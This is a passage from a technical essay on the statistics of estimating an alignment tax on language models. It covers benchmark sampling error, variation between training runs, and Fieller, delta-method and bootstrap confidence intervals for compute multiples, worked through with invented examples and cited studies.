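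Even so, an error of 1.4 points is too large for a developer trying to detect a one-point loss. To reduce it further, the developer would need more problems, no matter how many answers it sampled.

### Small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. It contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. On small benchmarks, the ordinary bootstrap and the clustered and paired versions of the normal interval also contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

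The normal interval has no width at a score of 0% or 100%. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. Both intervals have a lower end of about 84% for this model. They also recommend Bayesian methods for paired gaps and for grouped questions.

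In a paired comparison, two models may disagree on only a few questions even if the benchmark is not tiny. In another invented example, the baseline alone is right on seven of 100 questions and the treated model alone on one. The normal interval for the 6-point gap runs from 0.6 to 11.4, which appears to rule out zero. But if each of the eight disagreements were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time. This calculation, called the sign test, is easy to do exactly and protects against ruling out zero too readily.

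Competition mathematics sets are smaller still. AIME'24 has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, and AMC'23 has 40. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on the same questions, changing only the random seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. They call this variation a standard deviation in one passage, but the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the larger figures are more plausibly ranges.

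Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such benchmarks. They also found that running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Both recipes should therefore use the same hardware, software and sampling settings, or a difference in set-up could be mistaken for a tax.

Researchers still report gaps on these benchmarks from few answers. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare scores of 54.17% and 50.83% on the 30 questions of AIME'24, with four answers per question. The scores differ by four answers out of 120. By Wang's rule of thumb, prediction noise alone would give this gap a standard error of about 4.6 points. Their method also raised the same model's scores on eight other mathematics benchmarks, so their case does not depend on this gap.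 But a developer with only the AIME'24 result could not use it to estimate a compute multiple.

### This benchmark or the ability it samples

Data noise matters only when a claim extends beyond the questions on the test. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true/false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on this test, but the result doesn't reliably show that it is better at the skill, since another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

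The analyst must therefore choose between a claim about this exact benchmark and a claim about the ability it samples. Prediction noise affects both claims, and enough repeated answers will eliminate it, but question-sampling error affects only the claim about ability. The next table compares the two cases for the invented pair of models above, on 99 problems.

| Answers per problem | SE of the gap, this exact benchmark | SE of the gap, underlying ability |
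|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 points |

The choice hardly matters for these models with one answer per problem. With ten answers per problem, reporting the smaller figure as the uncertainty about ability understates that uncertainty by about 40%.

A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same problem as independent results, for example by counting five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 results. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, this typically made the interval for a single score about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. When they instead compared models with a paired bootstrap that resampled whole problems, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on their leaderboard at the 95% level.

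A claim about only the exact questions in a benchmark makes sense if the developer has promised to keep that benchmark's score above a threshold. An alignment tax is normally a claim about lost capability, so its standard error should include question-sampling error. Calculating that error treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite pool, which is an idealization. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from one website, not a random sample of all programming tasks. The interval therefore applies at best to questions written and selected in the same way. It also applies only to these two finished models, since another training run of either recipe would produce a different score.

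## Error from one training run to the next

The run-to-run spread is the standard deviation of a recipe's benchmark scores over many repeats of its training. It matters for an alignment tax because the developer wants to know how an intervention affects the recipe's scores, but has often trained only one model with the intervention and one without. Those two models would probably score differently even if the intervention had no effect.

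### Why repeated runs differ

A number called the random seed determines the random values at which a model's parameters start, and usually also the order in which the model sees its training data. Each adjustment to the parameters depends on all the earlier ones, so a small difference at the start leads to a different finished model.

Hardware can make runs differ even when the seed and the data order are the same. Computers round after every addition, so a total depends slightly on the order of the numbers, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. Rounding matters particularly in reinforcement learning, where a model practices on problems and receives rewards for good answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes small numerical mismatches between the software that generates a model's answers and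 the software that updates its parameters. With one training method, calculating the last layer more precisely raised the pass rate at which training levels off, from 0.52 to 0.61. This error was systematic rather than random, but it shows how sensitive the training can be to small numerical differences.

The score also depends on when training stops, because it moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a range of 1.7 points in scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. If those scores varied independently around a constant level, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

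### Why a longer test is not enough

Some differences between two training runs affect isolated questions, with each run getting some right that the other gets wrong. These differences tend to cancel over a long test. Other differences shift many scores in the same direction, for example when one run happens to end up better at arithmetic. A longer test measures such a difference more precisely but does not reduce it.

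Let q_i be the share of all possible training runs of a recipe that would get question i right, and let f be the average of q_i(1 − q_i) over the questions. Let τ be the standard deviation that the scores would still have on an unlimited number of questions. The run-to-run spread σ on a test of n questions is then approximately given by

σ² = τ² + f/n

Suppose τ is 0.5 points and f is 0.05 (invented numbers). With 1,000 questions, the spread is 0.87 points. With 14,000 questions it is 0.53, and no number of questions will bring it below 0.5. If the developer trains each recipe once, and both have this spread, the τ² terms add, so the gap has a standard error of at least 0.71 points. On a curve with a slope of 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, 0.71 points corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in compute.

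Heineman and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark size by drawing random subsets of questions from six benchmarks. All six improved with more questions up to about 1,000, but some improved little beyond that. Scores on the largest benchmark, which has more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, varied the most between checkpoints. Scores on a subset of only 300 questions from ARC Easy, a benchmark of simpler science questions, varied less.

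### Spreads measured in pretraining

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their initial parameter values. They scored 21 checkpoints of each run, calculated the spread in scores across the ten runs at each checkpoint, and averaged the results. They also reported the spread for the ten finished models separately.

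The table shows both figures in percentage points. The last column gives the question-sampling error of a single score, calculated from the average 95% intervals that Madaan and colleagues report. In MMLU-Cloze, a version of MMLU, the model does not see lettered options, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the answer texts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Spread, averaged over training | Spread, final checkpoint | Standard error from questions |
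|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| MMLU-Cloze | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

A developer who compares finished models needs the spread at the final checkpoint, but this estimate is less certain because it comes from only ten scores. On HumanEval, the final spread is higher than the average over training, perhaps because early checkpoints solve so few programming problems that their scores cannot differ much.

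When each recipe is trained only once, run-to-run variation gives the gap between their scores a standard error of √2 times the standard deviation across runs. On ARC Challenge, this standard error is 1.2 points, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.3 in compute if scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 2.6 if they rise by 3 points.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between training runs is generally well below the 95% interval for a single score. However, they compare one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. The average standard deviation is larger than one standard error from question sampling on 5 of the 14 tests: MMLU, Big Bench Hard, MATH, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

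These numbers are from 2024 and come from models that were weak even then, scoring about 12% on HumanEval and 4% on GSM8K. On the three benchmarks the team plotted, the spread stayed roughly constant as scores rose during training, so the team suggests that the estimates may also hold for models trained for longer. Results might vary more if the full training run were repeated with a new data order.

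### Using the last checkpoints instead of repeated runs

Few developers can afford ten runs of the same recipe, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to estimate the variation between runs. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten of which differed only in their initial parameter values and ten only in data order. For each run, they averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints to smooth out short-term fluctuations, then calculated the standard deviation of these averages across runs. They compared this with the standard deviation among the last 20 checkpoints within a run, which a developer can get from a single run with some extra testing.

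Across benchmarks, the variation in scores between checkpoints was strongly correlated with the variation between runs. R², which is 1 when all the points lie on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation, was 0.82 for runs that differed in initial values and 0.86 for runs that differed in data order. The team therefore uses checkpoint noise as its general measure of noise.

R² would be 1 if the run-to-run spread were exactly twice the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, so a high R² does not mean that the two standard deviations are equal. The team also divided each standard deviation by the average score, so part of the correlation could arise because dividing by a low score makes both values large. A developer who wants a spread in points can repeat a few runs at a small scale and calculate the ratio of run-to-run spread to checkpoint noise.

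The difference between two final checkpoints includes both the lasting difference between the runs and the short-term movement at the end of each. If each part has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, final scores have a standard deviation of about 0.57 points. Averaging the last several checkpoints of both models removes much of the short-term part without extra training. When Heineman and colleagues did this, results from small models put two training datasets in the same order as results from larger models in 71.3% of cases, up from 68.9%, on an average of 30 tasks measured in bits per byte.

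Score variation among a run's last checkpoints can be a poor estimate of the variation between seeds. If the learning rate falls almost to zero, the last checkpoints are nearly the same model and their scores hardly vary, although another seed could still give a different result. If the score is still rising, the trend makes the checkpoint noise look larger than it is. Checkpoints saved close together are also more alike than those saved far apart.

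A single odd checkpoint can also distort the noise estimate. Heineman and colleagues tested how many checkpoints they needed by sampling from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, samples of five or ten never gave a standard deviation within 20% of the figure for all 30. The estimate was off by more than 100% in 17% of the samples of five, which is also the chance that a sample of five from 30 includes any particular checkpoint. One bad checkpoint therefore probably produced most of the measured noise, and a plot of the scores would have shown it.

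They found that 20 checkpoints were enough on most benchmarks to get within 20% of the figure for all 30. This test is too lenient, because a sample of 20 from 30 is bound to resemble the whole. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the chance of getting within 20% of the true standard deviation is only about 78%. The real chance is lower because neighboring checkpoints are not fully independent.

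All of this evidence comes from pretraining. An alignment intervention may come later, in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where runs can fail in ways that the last checkpoints of a successful run would not show.

### Repeated runs after pretraining

Khatri and colleagues ran a reinforcement-learning recipe called ScaleRL three times, training on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve of pass rate against compute to each run. The fitted ceiling was about 0.61 and varied by ±0.02 between runs. They used this margin to decide whether a change to the recipe really affects the ceiling.

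The margin applies to the fitted ceiling, so it includes some curve-fitting error and is not the spread of scores at a given amount of compute. An error in the ceiling still affects the compute multiple, because the curve's slope depends on the ceiling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline reaches a pass rate of 0.56 and the treated model 0.55, both starting from 0.30, and that the curve has an exponent of 2, which is close to ScaleRL's. The one-point loss gives M = 1.09 if the ceiling is 0.63 and M = 1.18 if it is 0.59.

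Scores can vary much more between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds, which changed the initial values of the added parameters and the data order. The scores on a fixed set of 1,000 questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7.

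The low score came mainly from the logic questions, where the result fell from 56.2 in the first run to 35.6 in the second. The second model also did not answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Before this test, the team had compared datasets and training recipes using single runs, and every difference they had found was smaller than 7.7 points. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one effect of a similar size, 6.9 points, because it came from a comparison of 15 separately trained models.

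Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points, but they do not say which measure of variation they mean. The range of 7.7 points is 2.3 times 3.4, but a range is not directly comparable to the half-width of an interval. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points is about 2.5 times that.

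Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, mostly from fixed cameras. They state that the choice of test items is the dominant source of uncertainty. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, three times with different seeds, and the standard deviations on five tasks were between 0.09 and 0.42 points. On the 163 scored items that test whether a model can verify that an event took place, the standard deviation was 0.31 points, while the 95% interval from resampling the items was ±7.6 points.

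The two results don't conflict, because Bhat and colleagues tested the same trained model three times. Their settings made it choose the most probable word at every step, so its answers could hardly change, and they label the result as decoding randomness only. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used equally deterministic settings but trained a new model each time. The same system could therefore have scores that barely change when someone repeats the test but change by several points when someone repeats the training.

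A developer estimating an alignment tax has to account for variation between training runs, because the full-size model will come from a new run. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore it, since they will use those exact models. Many papers report "variance across seeds" without saying whether the seeds controlled training or only the sampling of answers, which is worth checking before using the number.

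### How well a few runs measure the spread

An estimate of the spread between runs is imprecise when it comes from only a few runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and r runs give an estimate σ̂, then (r − 1)σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows the resulting 95% interval for σ as a multiple of σ̂.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
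|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the training spread of the Greek models. At the lower end, the training spread would be only slightly larger than the question-sampling error. The spread of the ceiling estimated from the three ScaleRL runs has the same relative uncertainty.

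Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The final spread of 0.12 points on HellaSwag has an interval from 0.08 to 0.22, so the true value may be no lower than the average of 0.21 over training. Choosing the benchmark with the smallest measured spread from a long list is therefore risky, because some benchmarks will show a small spread by chance.

If two recipes have the same true spread, the developer can pool their runs to estimate it by averaging the squared standard deviations. Three baseline runs and three treated runs together have four degrees of freedom, which gives the same interval as five runs of one recipe. The recipes do not need to have the same average score.

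The interval also assumes that results are normally distributed, which may be wrong when runs occasionally fail. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think their results look more like occasional failure than ordinary variation, with roughly one run in three coming out about 8 points low. One failure in three runs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the rate were one in three for both recipes, a developer with one run of each would have a 44% chance that exactly one failed. The intervention would then appear to lower or raise the score by about 8 points even if it had no effect.

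### Counting the same flips twice

Adding the squares of the paired standard error from the questions and each recipe's run-to-run spread, then taking the square root, usually overstates the total error because it counts some flips twice. Many of the disagreements behind the paired standard error are flips that two runs of the baseline would also show, and the run-to-run spread already includes them in the term f/n.

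The solution is to add only τ², the part that a longer test would not remove. To estimate it, the developer compares two runs of the same recipe question by question and counts the share δ of questions that only one of them gets right. Two runs disagree on question i with probability 2q_i(1 − q_i), so f is half of δ, and

τ² = σ² − δ/(2n)

The standard error of the gap, with one run of each recipe, is then

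√(paired SE² + τ² of the baseline + τ² of the treated recipe)

In the earlier invented example, the baseline and the treated model disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the paired standard error is 1.0 point. If both recipes have a run-to-run spread of 0.7 points, and two runs of either recipe disagree on 8% of the questions, then the flips account for 0.63 points of the spread, which leaves a τ of 0.3 points. The correct standard error is then 1.09 points, while adding the whole spread gives 1.41 points, which is about 30% too large.

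If the claim is only about this exact benchmark, the developer should leave out the paired error and combine the two spreads, which gives 0.99 points.

Flips could explain most of the spreads that Madaan and colleagues measured. Without lasting differences between runs, two runs would have to disagree on about 3% of the questions in HellaSwag, 10% in HumanEval and 18% in ARC Challenge to produce the final spreads. Models that miss many questions could plausibly disagree this often, so on these benchmarks the paired error may already include almost all of the variation from training.

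On MMLU, however, the measured spread was 0.49 points at the end and 0.57 on average, which is more than independent flips can produce. Their limit is the question-sampling error of a single score, which is 0.37 points. The runs must therefore have differed on many questions in the same direction, unless ten runs overstated the spread. The models scored close to chance, so one possible cause is that each run favored a particular answer letter, and its score depended on how often that letter was right. The shared differences are clearer in the Greek models. Even if flips accounted for the full 1.7 points of sampling error, τ would be about 4 points, and a paired error from one run of each recipe would leave out nearly all of it.

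Two runs are usually enough to estimate δ, because it is an average over many questions, but estimating σ takes many more. With three runs, the formula for τ² can easily give a negative number. The usual choice is then to set τ to zero, but this could hide a real spread if the three runs happened to be alike. A developer in this position can report the paired error alone as the lower figure and the simple sum as the higher one. In the invented example, these would be 1.0 and 1.41 points, though the higher figure is only as reliable as the estimate of σ.

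## Putting an interval on the compute multiple

Take an invented experiment with one run of each recipe, in which the treated model scores 1 point below the baseline. Between training runs, the scores of either recipe have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on this fixed set of questions. The limited number of questions adds an error of 0.4 points to the gap. This figure leaves out answers that flip from run to run, which the 0.5 already covers. The standard error of the gap is therefore

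√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.81

and its 95% interval, 1 ± 1.96 × 0.81, runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points.

### Converting the interval when the slope is known

Because M = 10^(gap/s) increases with the gap, the developer can convert each end of the interval to a compute multiple. The table shows the results for three slopes.

| Slope (points per tenfold compute) | Estimate of M | 95% interval for M |
|---|---|---|
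| 10 | 1.26 | 0.87 to 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 0.63 to 7.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.26 to 390 |

Every row has the same gap and the same error. The experiment rules out a twofold compute multiple on the steep curve, but it can't rule out a multiple of several hundred on the shallow one.

It is safest to do all the calculations for these intervals in log10 M and convert only the final numbers. At a slope of 3, the ends of the interval are the estimate divided and multiplied by 3.4, so the interval is symmetric in log10 M but not in M. A developer who instead calculated a standard error for M itself, and went 1.96 standard errors either way, would get an interval from −0.5 to 4.8. A negative multiple is meaningless, and the upper end is too low. The compute penalty is also misleading, because its interval runs from −58% to 86% around an estimate of 54%, which makes the upper end look much closer to the estimate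 than the lower one.

Wide, asymmetric intervals are normal for compute multiples. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A year of progress is then equivalent to 2.7 times the compute, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Whatever the slope, all three intervals in the table contain 1, because the interval for the gap contains zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the intervention is a tax or a gain. If the intervention had no effect, the developer would still measure a loss of 1 point or more about 11% of the time. But the result is not evidence that the tax is small, since at a slope of 3 a sevenfold tax is as compatible with the data as a 37% saving in compute.

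### Fieller's interval

In practice the slope is also an estimate. Suppose the ladder gives a slope of 3 with a standard error of 1. A short ladder could easily be this imprecise. If scores vary by 0.5 points between runs, fitting a line to three baseline runs with compute C, C/2 and C/4 gives a standard error of about 1.2. For now, assume the errors in the gap and the slope are independent.

The logarithm of M is the ratio of two noisy quantities, gap/s. The British statistician Edgar Fieller found the standard interval for such a ratio, and Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, gives a practical guide to it. Instead of starting from the estimate, the method goes through every possible value r of log10 M and asks whether the data are compatible with it. If r is the true value, then the true gap equals r times the true slope, and the measured quantity

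gap − r × s

differs from zero only by chance. Its variance is SE_gap² + r² × SE_s², where SE_gap and SE_s are the two standard errors. The 95% interval contains every r for which

(gap − r × s)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_gap² + r² × SE_s²)

This is a quadratic inequality in r. To write down the solution, define

g = (1.96 × SE_s / s)²

which compares the uncertainty in the slope with the slope itself. If g is below 1, the limits for log10 M are

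[ gap/s ± (1.96/s) × √( (1 − g) × SE_gap² + (gap/s)² × SE_s² ) ] / (1 − g)

When the slope is known exactly, g is zero and the formula reduces to the simple conversion. In the example, g = (1.96 × 1/3)² = 0.43, and the limits for log10 M are −0.22 and 1.38. The interval for M therefore runs from 0.61 to 24, compared with 0.63 to 7.3 for a known slope.

The interval widens almost entirely at the upper end because the data are compatible with a slope well below 3, and a shallow slope turns a loss of 1 or 2 points into a very large multiple. The next table shows how the interval grows with the error in the slope, keeping the gap at 1 ± 0.81 and the slope estimate at 3.

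| Standard error of the slope | g | 95% interval for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 to 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.63 to 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.61 to 24 |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.57 to 21,000 |
| 1.6 | 1.09 | no upper limit |
| 2 | 1.71 | every value |

The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the developer knows the standard errors well. If they come from the scatter of five ladder models around a fitted line, only three degrees of freedom remain, and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18. With this multiplier, a slope of 3 ± 1 gives g = 1.12, so the interval has no upper limit. A developer who knows the run-to-run spread from other experiments does not need the larger multiplier.

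### Intervals without an upper limit

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows why the interval behaves this way. The two estimates form a point on a graph with the slope on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. An ellipse around this point extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The steepness of each line through the origin is a value of log10 M, and Fieller's interval consists of the values whose lines meet the ellipse.

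If the ellipse lies entirely to the right of the vertical axis, these lines form a wedge and the interval has a lower and an upper limit. When g reaches 1, the ellipse touches the vertical axis, where the slope is zero. The wedge then includes arbitrarily steep lines, so M has no upper limit. If the ellipse also covers the origin, every line through the origin meets it, and the data exclude no value of M.

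With a standard error of 1.6 in the example, Fieller's method excludes only multiples between about 0.0000001 and 0.54. The multiples below this range come from negative slopes, which would mean models get worse with more compute. A developer who is certain that the slope is positive can drop them and report that M is at least 0.54. Dropping them lowers the coverage (the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value), but never below 90%.

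Any valid method must sometimes produce an unlimited interval, so getting one does not mean the method is defective. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved this in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*. Their result covers inverse regression, which means estimating the point at which a fitted line reaches a given height. A developer does this when looking up a treated model's score on the baseline curve. For such problems, no interval with a finite average length can guarantee coverage above zero.

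Nearly identical data can come from hugely different multiples. If the true gap is 1 point, log10 M is 10 when the slope is 0.1 and 100 when it is 0.01. If the slope is estimated with a standard error of 1, no experiment of this size can distinguish the two slopes. A method that always returns a finite interval will give much the same interval in both cases, and if the slope is close enough to zero, that interval will almost always lie below the true multiple. More data do not entirely remove the problem. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that the minimum coverage of a finite interval is zero for any fixed sample size.

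This applies to the worst case, in which the true slope could be arbitrarily close to zero. A developer with good evidence from elsewhere that the slope is at least 1 can legitimately state an upper limit, though the limit then depends on that evidence. In the example, it would be roughly 390, the upper end for a slope of exactly 1.

Reporting the multiple only when its interval is finite, and otherwise treating the experiment as a failure, can't be justified, because the coverage among the finite intervals can fall to zero (Tsao, 1998). Finite intervals are more likely when the measured slope happens to be too steep, and too steep a slope makes the tax look too small.

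### Simpler methods and where they fail

The simplest alternative is to treat the measured slope as exact and divide the gap's interval by it. Franz calls this the zero-variance method. Researchers who measure software speed face the same choice when they report the ratio of two running times. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, surveyed 122 papers from 2011 and found that 65 reported such a ratio. Only three of these gave an uncertainty for it, and two of the three apparently treated the old system's time as exact.

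The interval from this shortcut includes a value r when gap − r × s is within 1.96 × SE_gap of zero, but the standard error of gap − r × s is √(SE_gap² + r² × SE_s²). With the example's standard errors of 0.81 and 1, how often the interval contains the true multiple depends only on that multiple.

| True M | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 54% |
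| 1,000 | 39% |

The shortcut is therefore adequate for small taxes but misleading for large ones. In Franz's simulations, it worked when the numerator had a larger relative error than the denominator. That rule is too loose, because coverage is only 83% when the two relative errors are equal. In the example, the relative errors are 81% for the gap and 33% for the slope, so coverage is close to 95%.

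The delta method takes the slope's error into account by approximating the ratio with a straight line around the estimate. For independent errors, the standard error of log10 M is

(gap/s) × √( (SE_gap/gap)² + (SE_s/s)² )

which comes to 0.29 in the example. The interval for M runs from 0.57 to 8.1. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses the same method for scores predicted from a fitted curve. It calculates how much the prediction changes with each parameter of the fit, and combines this with the variances and covariances of the parameters. It also replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier appropriate to the number of models.

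The delta interval is always finite and symmetric in log10 M, but the real uncertainty extends much further upward. In the example, with a true gap of 1 and a true slope of 3, the interval still covers the true multiple slightly more than 95% of the time. When it misses, though, the true multiple is nearly always above the upper end, and understating the multiple is the worse error for someone deciding whether a tax is acceptable.

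The delta method can also obscure whether there is a tax at all. Suppose the gap is 2 points instead of 1, with the other numbers unchanged. Its interval, 0.4 to 3.6 points, excludes zero. Fieller's interval for M runs from 1.35 to about 160 and excludes 1, as it always does when the gap's interval excludes zero. The delta interval runs from 0.95 to 23 and includes 1 because of the uncertainty in the slope, so it allows for a gain even though the gap's interval rules one out.

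A third method, described by Von Luxburg and Franz, needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors. It divides one interval by the other and takes the most extreme ratios. If each is a 95% interval, the result covers the true ratio at least 90% of the time. In the example, this gives an interval from 0.27 to about 310. This is so much wider than Fieller's interval that the method is mainly useful as a quick check.

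### The bootstrap

Fieller's method and the delta method both treat the curve as straight between the two scores. Where it bends noticeably, the developer can use a bootstrap that repeats the whole calculation on simulated data:

1. Draw a new set of questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and score every model on the same draw. If the questions come in groups, draw whole groups.
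2. Add a random shift to each model's score, including the treated model's. Its standard deviation should be τ, the part of the run-to-run spread that a longer test would not remove.
3. Fit the baseline curve again from scratch, not from the finished fit.
4. Look up both scores on the new curve and record log10 M.
5. After several thousand rounds, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Refitting keeps the parameters consistent with one another. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03. For a baseline loss of 2.00 and a treated loss of 2.01, changing only the irreducible loss by two standard errors either way moves M between 1.25 and 1.55. A higher irreducible loss raises M, but it usually goes with a steeper exponent, which lowers M, so changing one parameter at a time gives the wrong range.

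If the developer has several runs of each size, the bootstrap can resample those runs instead of adding simulated shifts. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) fine-tunes each model size several times and puts an interval on the slope using 1,000 rounds of a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at more than one level.

The conclusion can depend on which levels the bootstrap resamples. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) measured how much training data a small network saves if its design reflects a rotational symmetry in the task. The exchange rate is the slope of the saving against the size of the symmetry group, both on logarithmic scales, and theory predicts a value of 1. The estimate from seven group sizes was 1.28. A bootstrap with one level gave an interval from 0.92 to 2.05, which excludes zero, but resampling both the random seeds and the group sizes gave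 −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. The wider interval was more realistic, since repeating the experiment with a finer range of dataset sizes gave an estimate of −0.82.

The next table compares the methods on the running example. The bootstrap draws the gap and the slope from normal distributions with the stated standard errors, and uses a straight line for the curve.

| Method | Slope 3 ± 1 | Slope 3 ± 1.6 |
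|---|---|---|
| Slope treated as exact | 0.63 to 7.3 | 0.63 to 7.3 |
| Delta method | 0.57 to 8.1 | 0.50 to 9.3 |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 0.60 to 23 | about 0.14 to 400 |
| Fieller | 0.61 to 24 | 0.54 or more |

With the smaller error, the bootstrap nearly reproduces Fieller's interval. With the larger one, it gives a finite upper end that the data do not support. About 3% of the simulated slopes are then negative, which turns large losses into apparent gains and also distorts the lower end. The developer should count a round with a positive gap and a slope of zero or less as an unlimited multiple instead of discarding it. If more than 2.5% of all rounds are like this, the interval has no upper limit.

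Franz recommends the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. A slope of 3 ± 1 is exactly at that limit, and the delta method's upper end is already too low by a factor of three. A stricter limit is sensible for compute multiples, because exponentiating log10 M magnifies any error in it. If the slope's standard error is less than about a sixth of the slope, as in the second row of the earlier table, the methods give similar answers. If it is larger, Fieller's method is the better choice for a nearly straight curve, and it takes only one more line of arithmetic than the delta method.

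The differences can be large in real data as well. For one published ratio whose denominator was barely distinguishable from zero, Franz calculated an upper limit of 498 with Fieller's method, while the alternatives put it below 10. In Mendelian randomization, researchers estimate a causal effect by dividing one genetic association by another, and *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* also suggests Fieller's method when the denominator is weak.

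Hwang's bootstrap, which Franz describes, can also return unlimited intervals. It resamples the quantity (gap − r × s) divided by its standard error, with r set to the original estimate, and the resulting percentiles replace 1.96 in Fieller's inequality. It performed as well as Fieller's method in Franz's simulations, but both it and the ordinary bootstrap fell slightly short of the intended coverage with fewer than 15 observations, and a ladder of five runs is well below that number.

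### When the gap and the slope share a run

The errors in the gap and the slope are usually correlated, not independent as assumed so far, because the baseline run at compute C appears in both. If that run scores too high by chance, the measured gap is too large. The slope is also too steep, because the run is the top of the ladder. The two errors partly cancel in the ratio.

Fieller's method handles this with one extra term. If c is the covariance of the two errors, the variance of gap − r × s becomes

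SE_gap² − 2 × r × c + r² × SE_s²

For a straight line fitted to the ladder, c is the variance between baseline runs multiplied by the weight of the top run in the slope. The correlation between the gap and the slope is 0.43 for the three-run ladder described earlier. With a correlation of 0.4 and a slope of 3 ± 1, the interval for M is 0.50 to 9.6. Ignoring the shared run would give 0.61 to 24.

A longer ladder of baseline runs reduces the slope's error. If the curve is straight and the spread is still 0.5 points, five runs from C/100 to C lower the standard error of the slope to 0.32. With the correlation included, the interval is 0.61 to 6.7, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap. The assumption of a straight curve matters because, over a factor of 100 in compute, the slope near C may differ considerably from the average.

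The bootstrap includes the correlation automatically if each round uses the same simulated baseline score for the gap and the curve. Drawing the gap and the slope separately would leave the correlation out.

### The same problem in drug testing

Pharmacologists have estimated horizontal distances between curves for most of a century. In a bioassay, they measure the strength of a preparation by its effect on animals, cells or other living material. They give several doses of a standard preparation and a test preparation, and plot the responses against the logarithm of the dose. The relative potency is the factor by which the doses differ when the responses are equal. Fieller developed his method partly for this purpose, and his 1940 paper was about the standardization of insulin.

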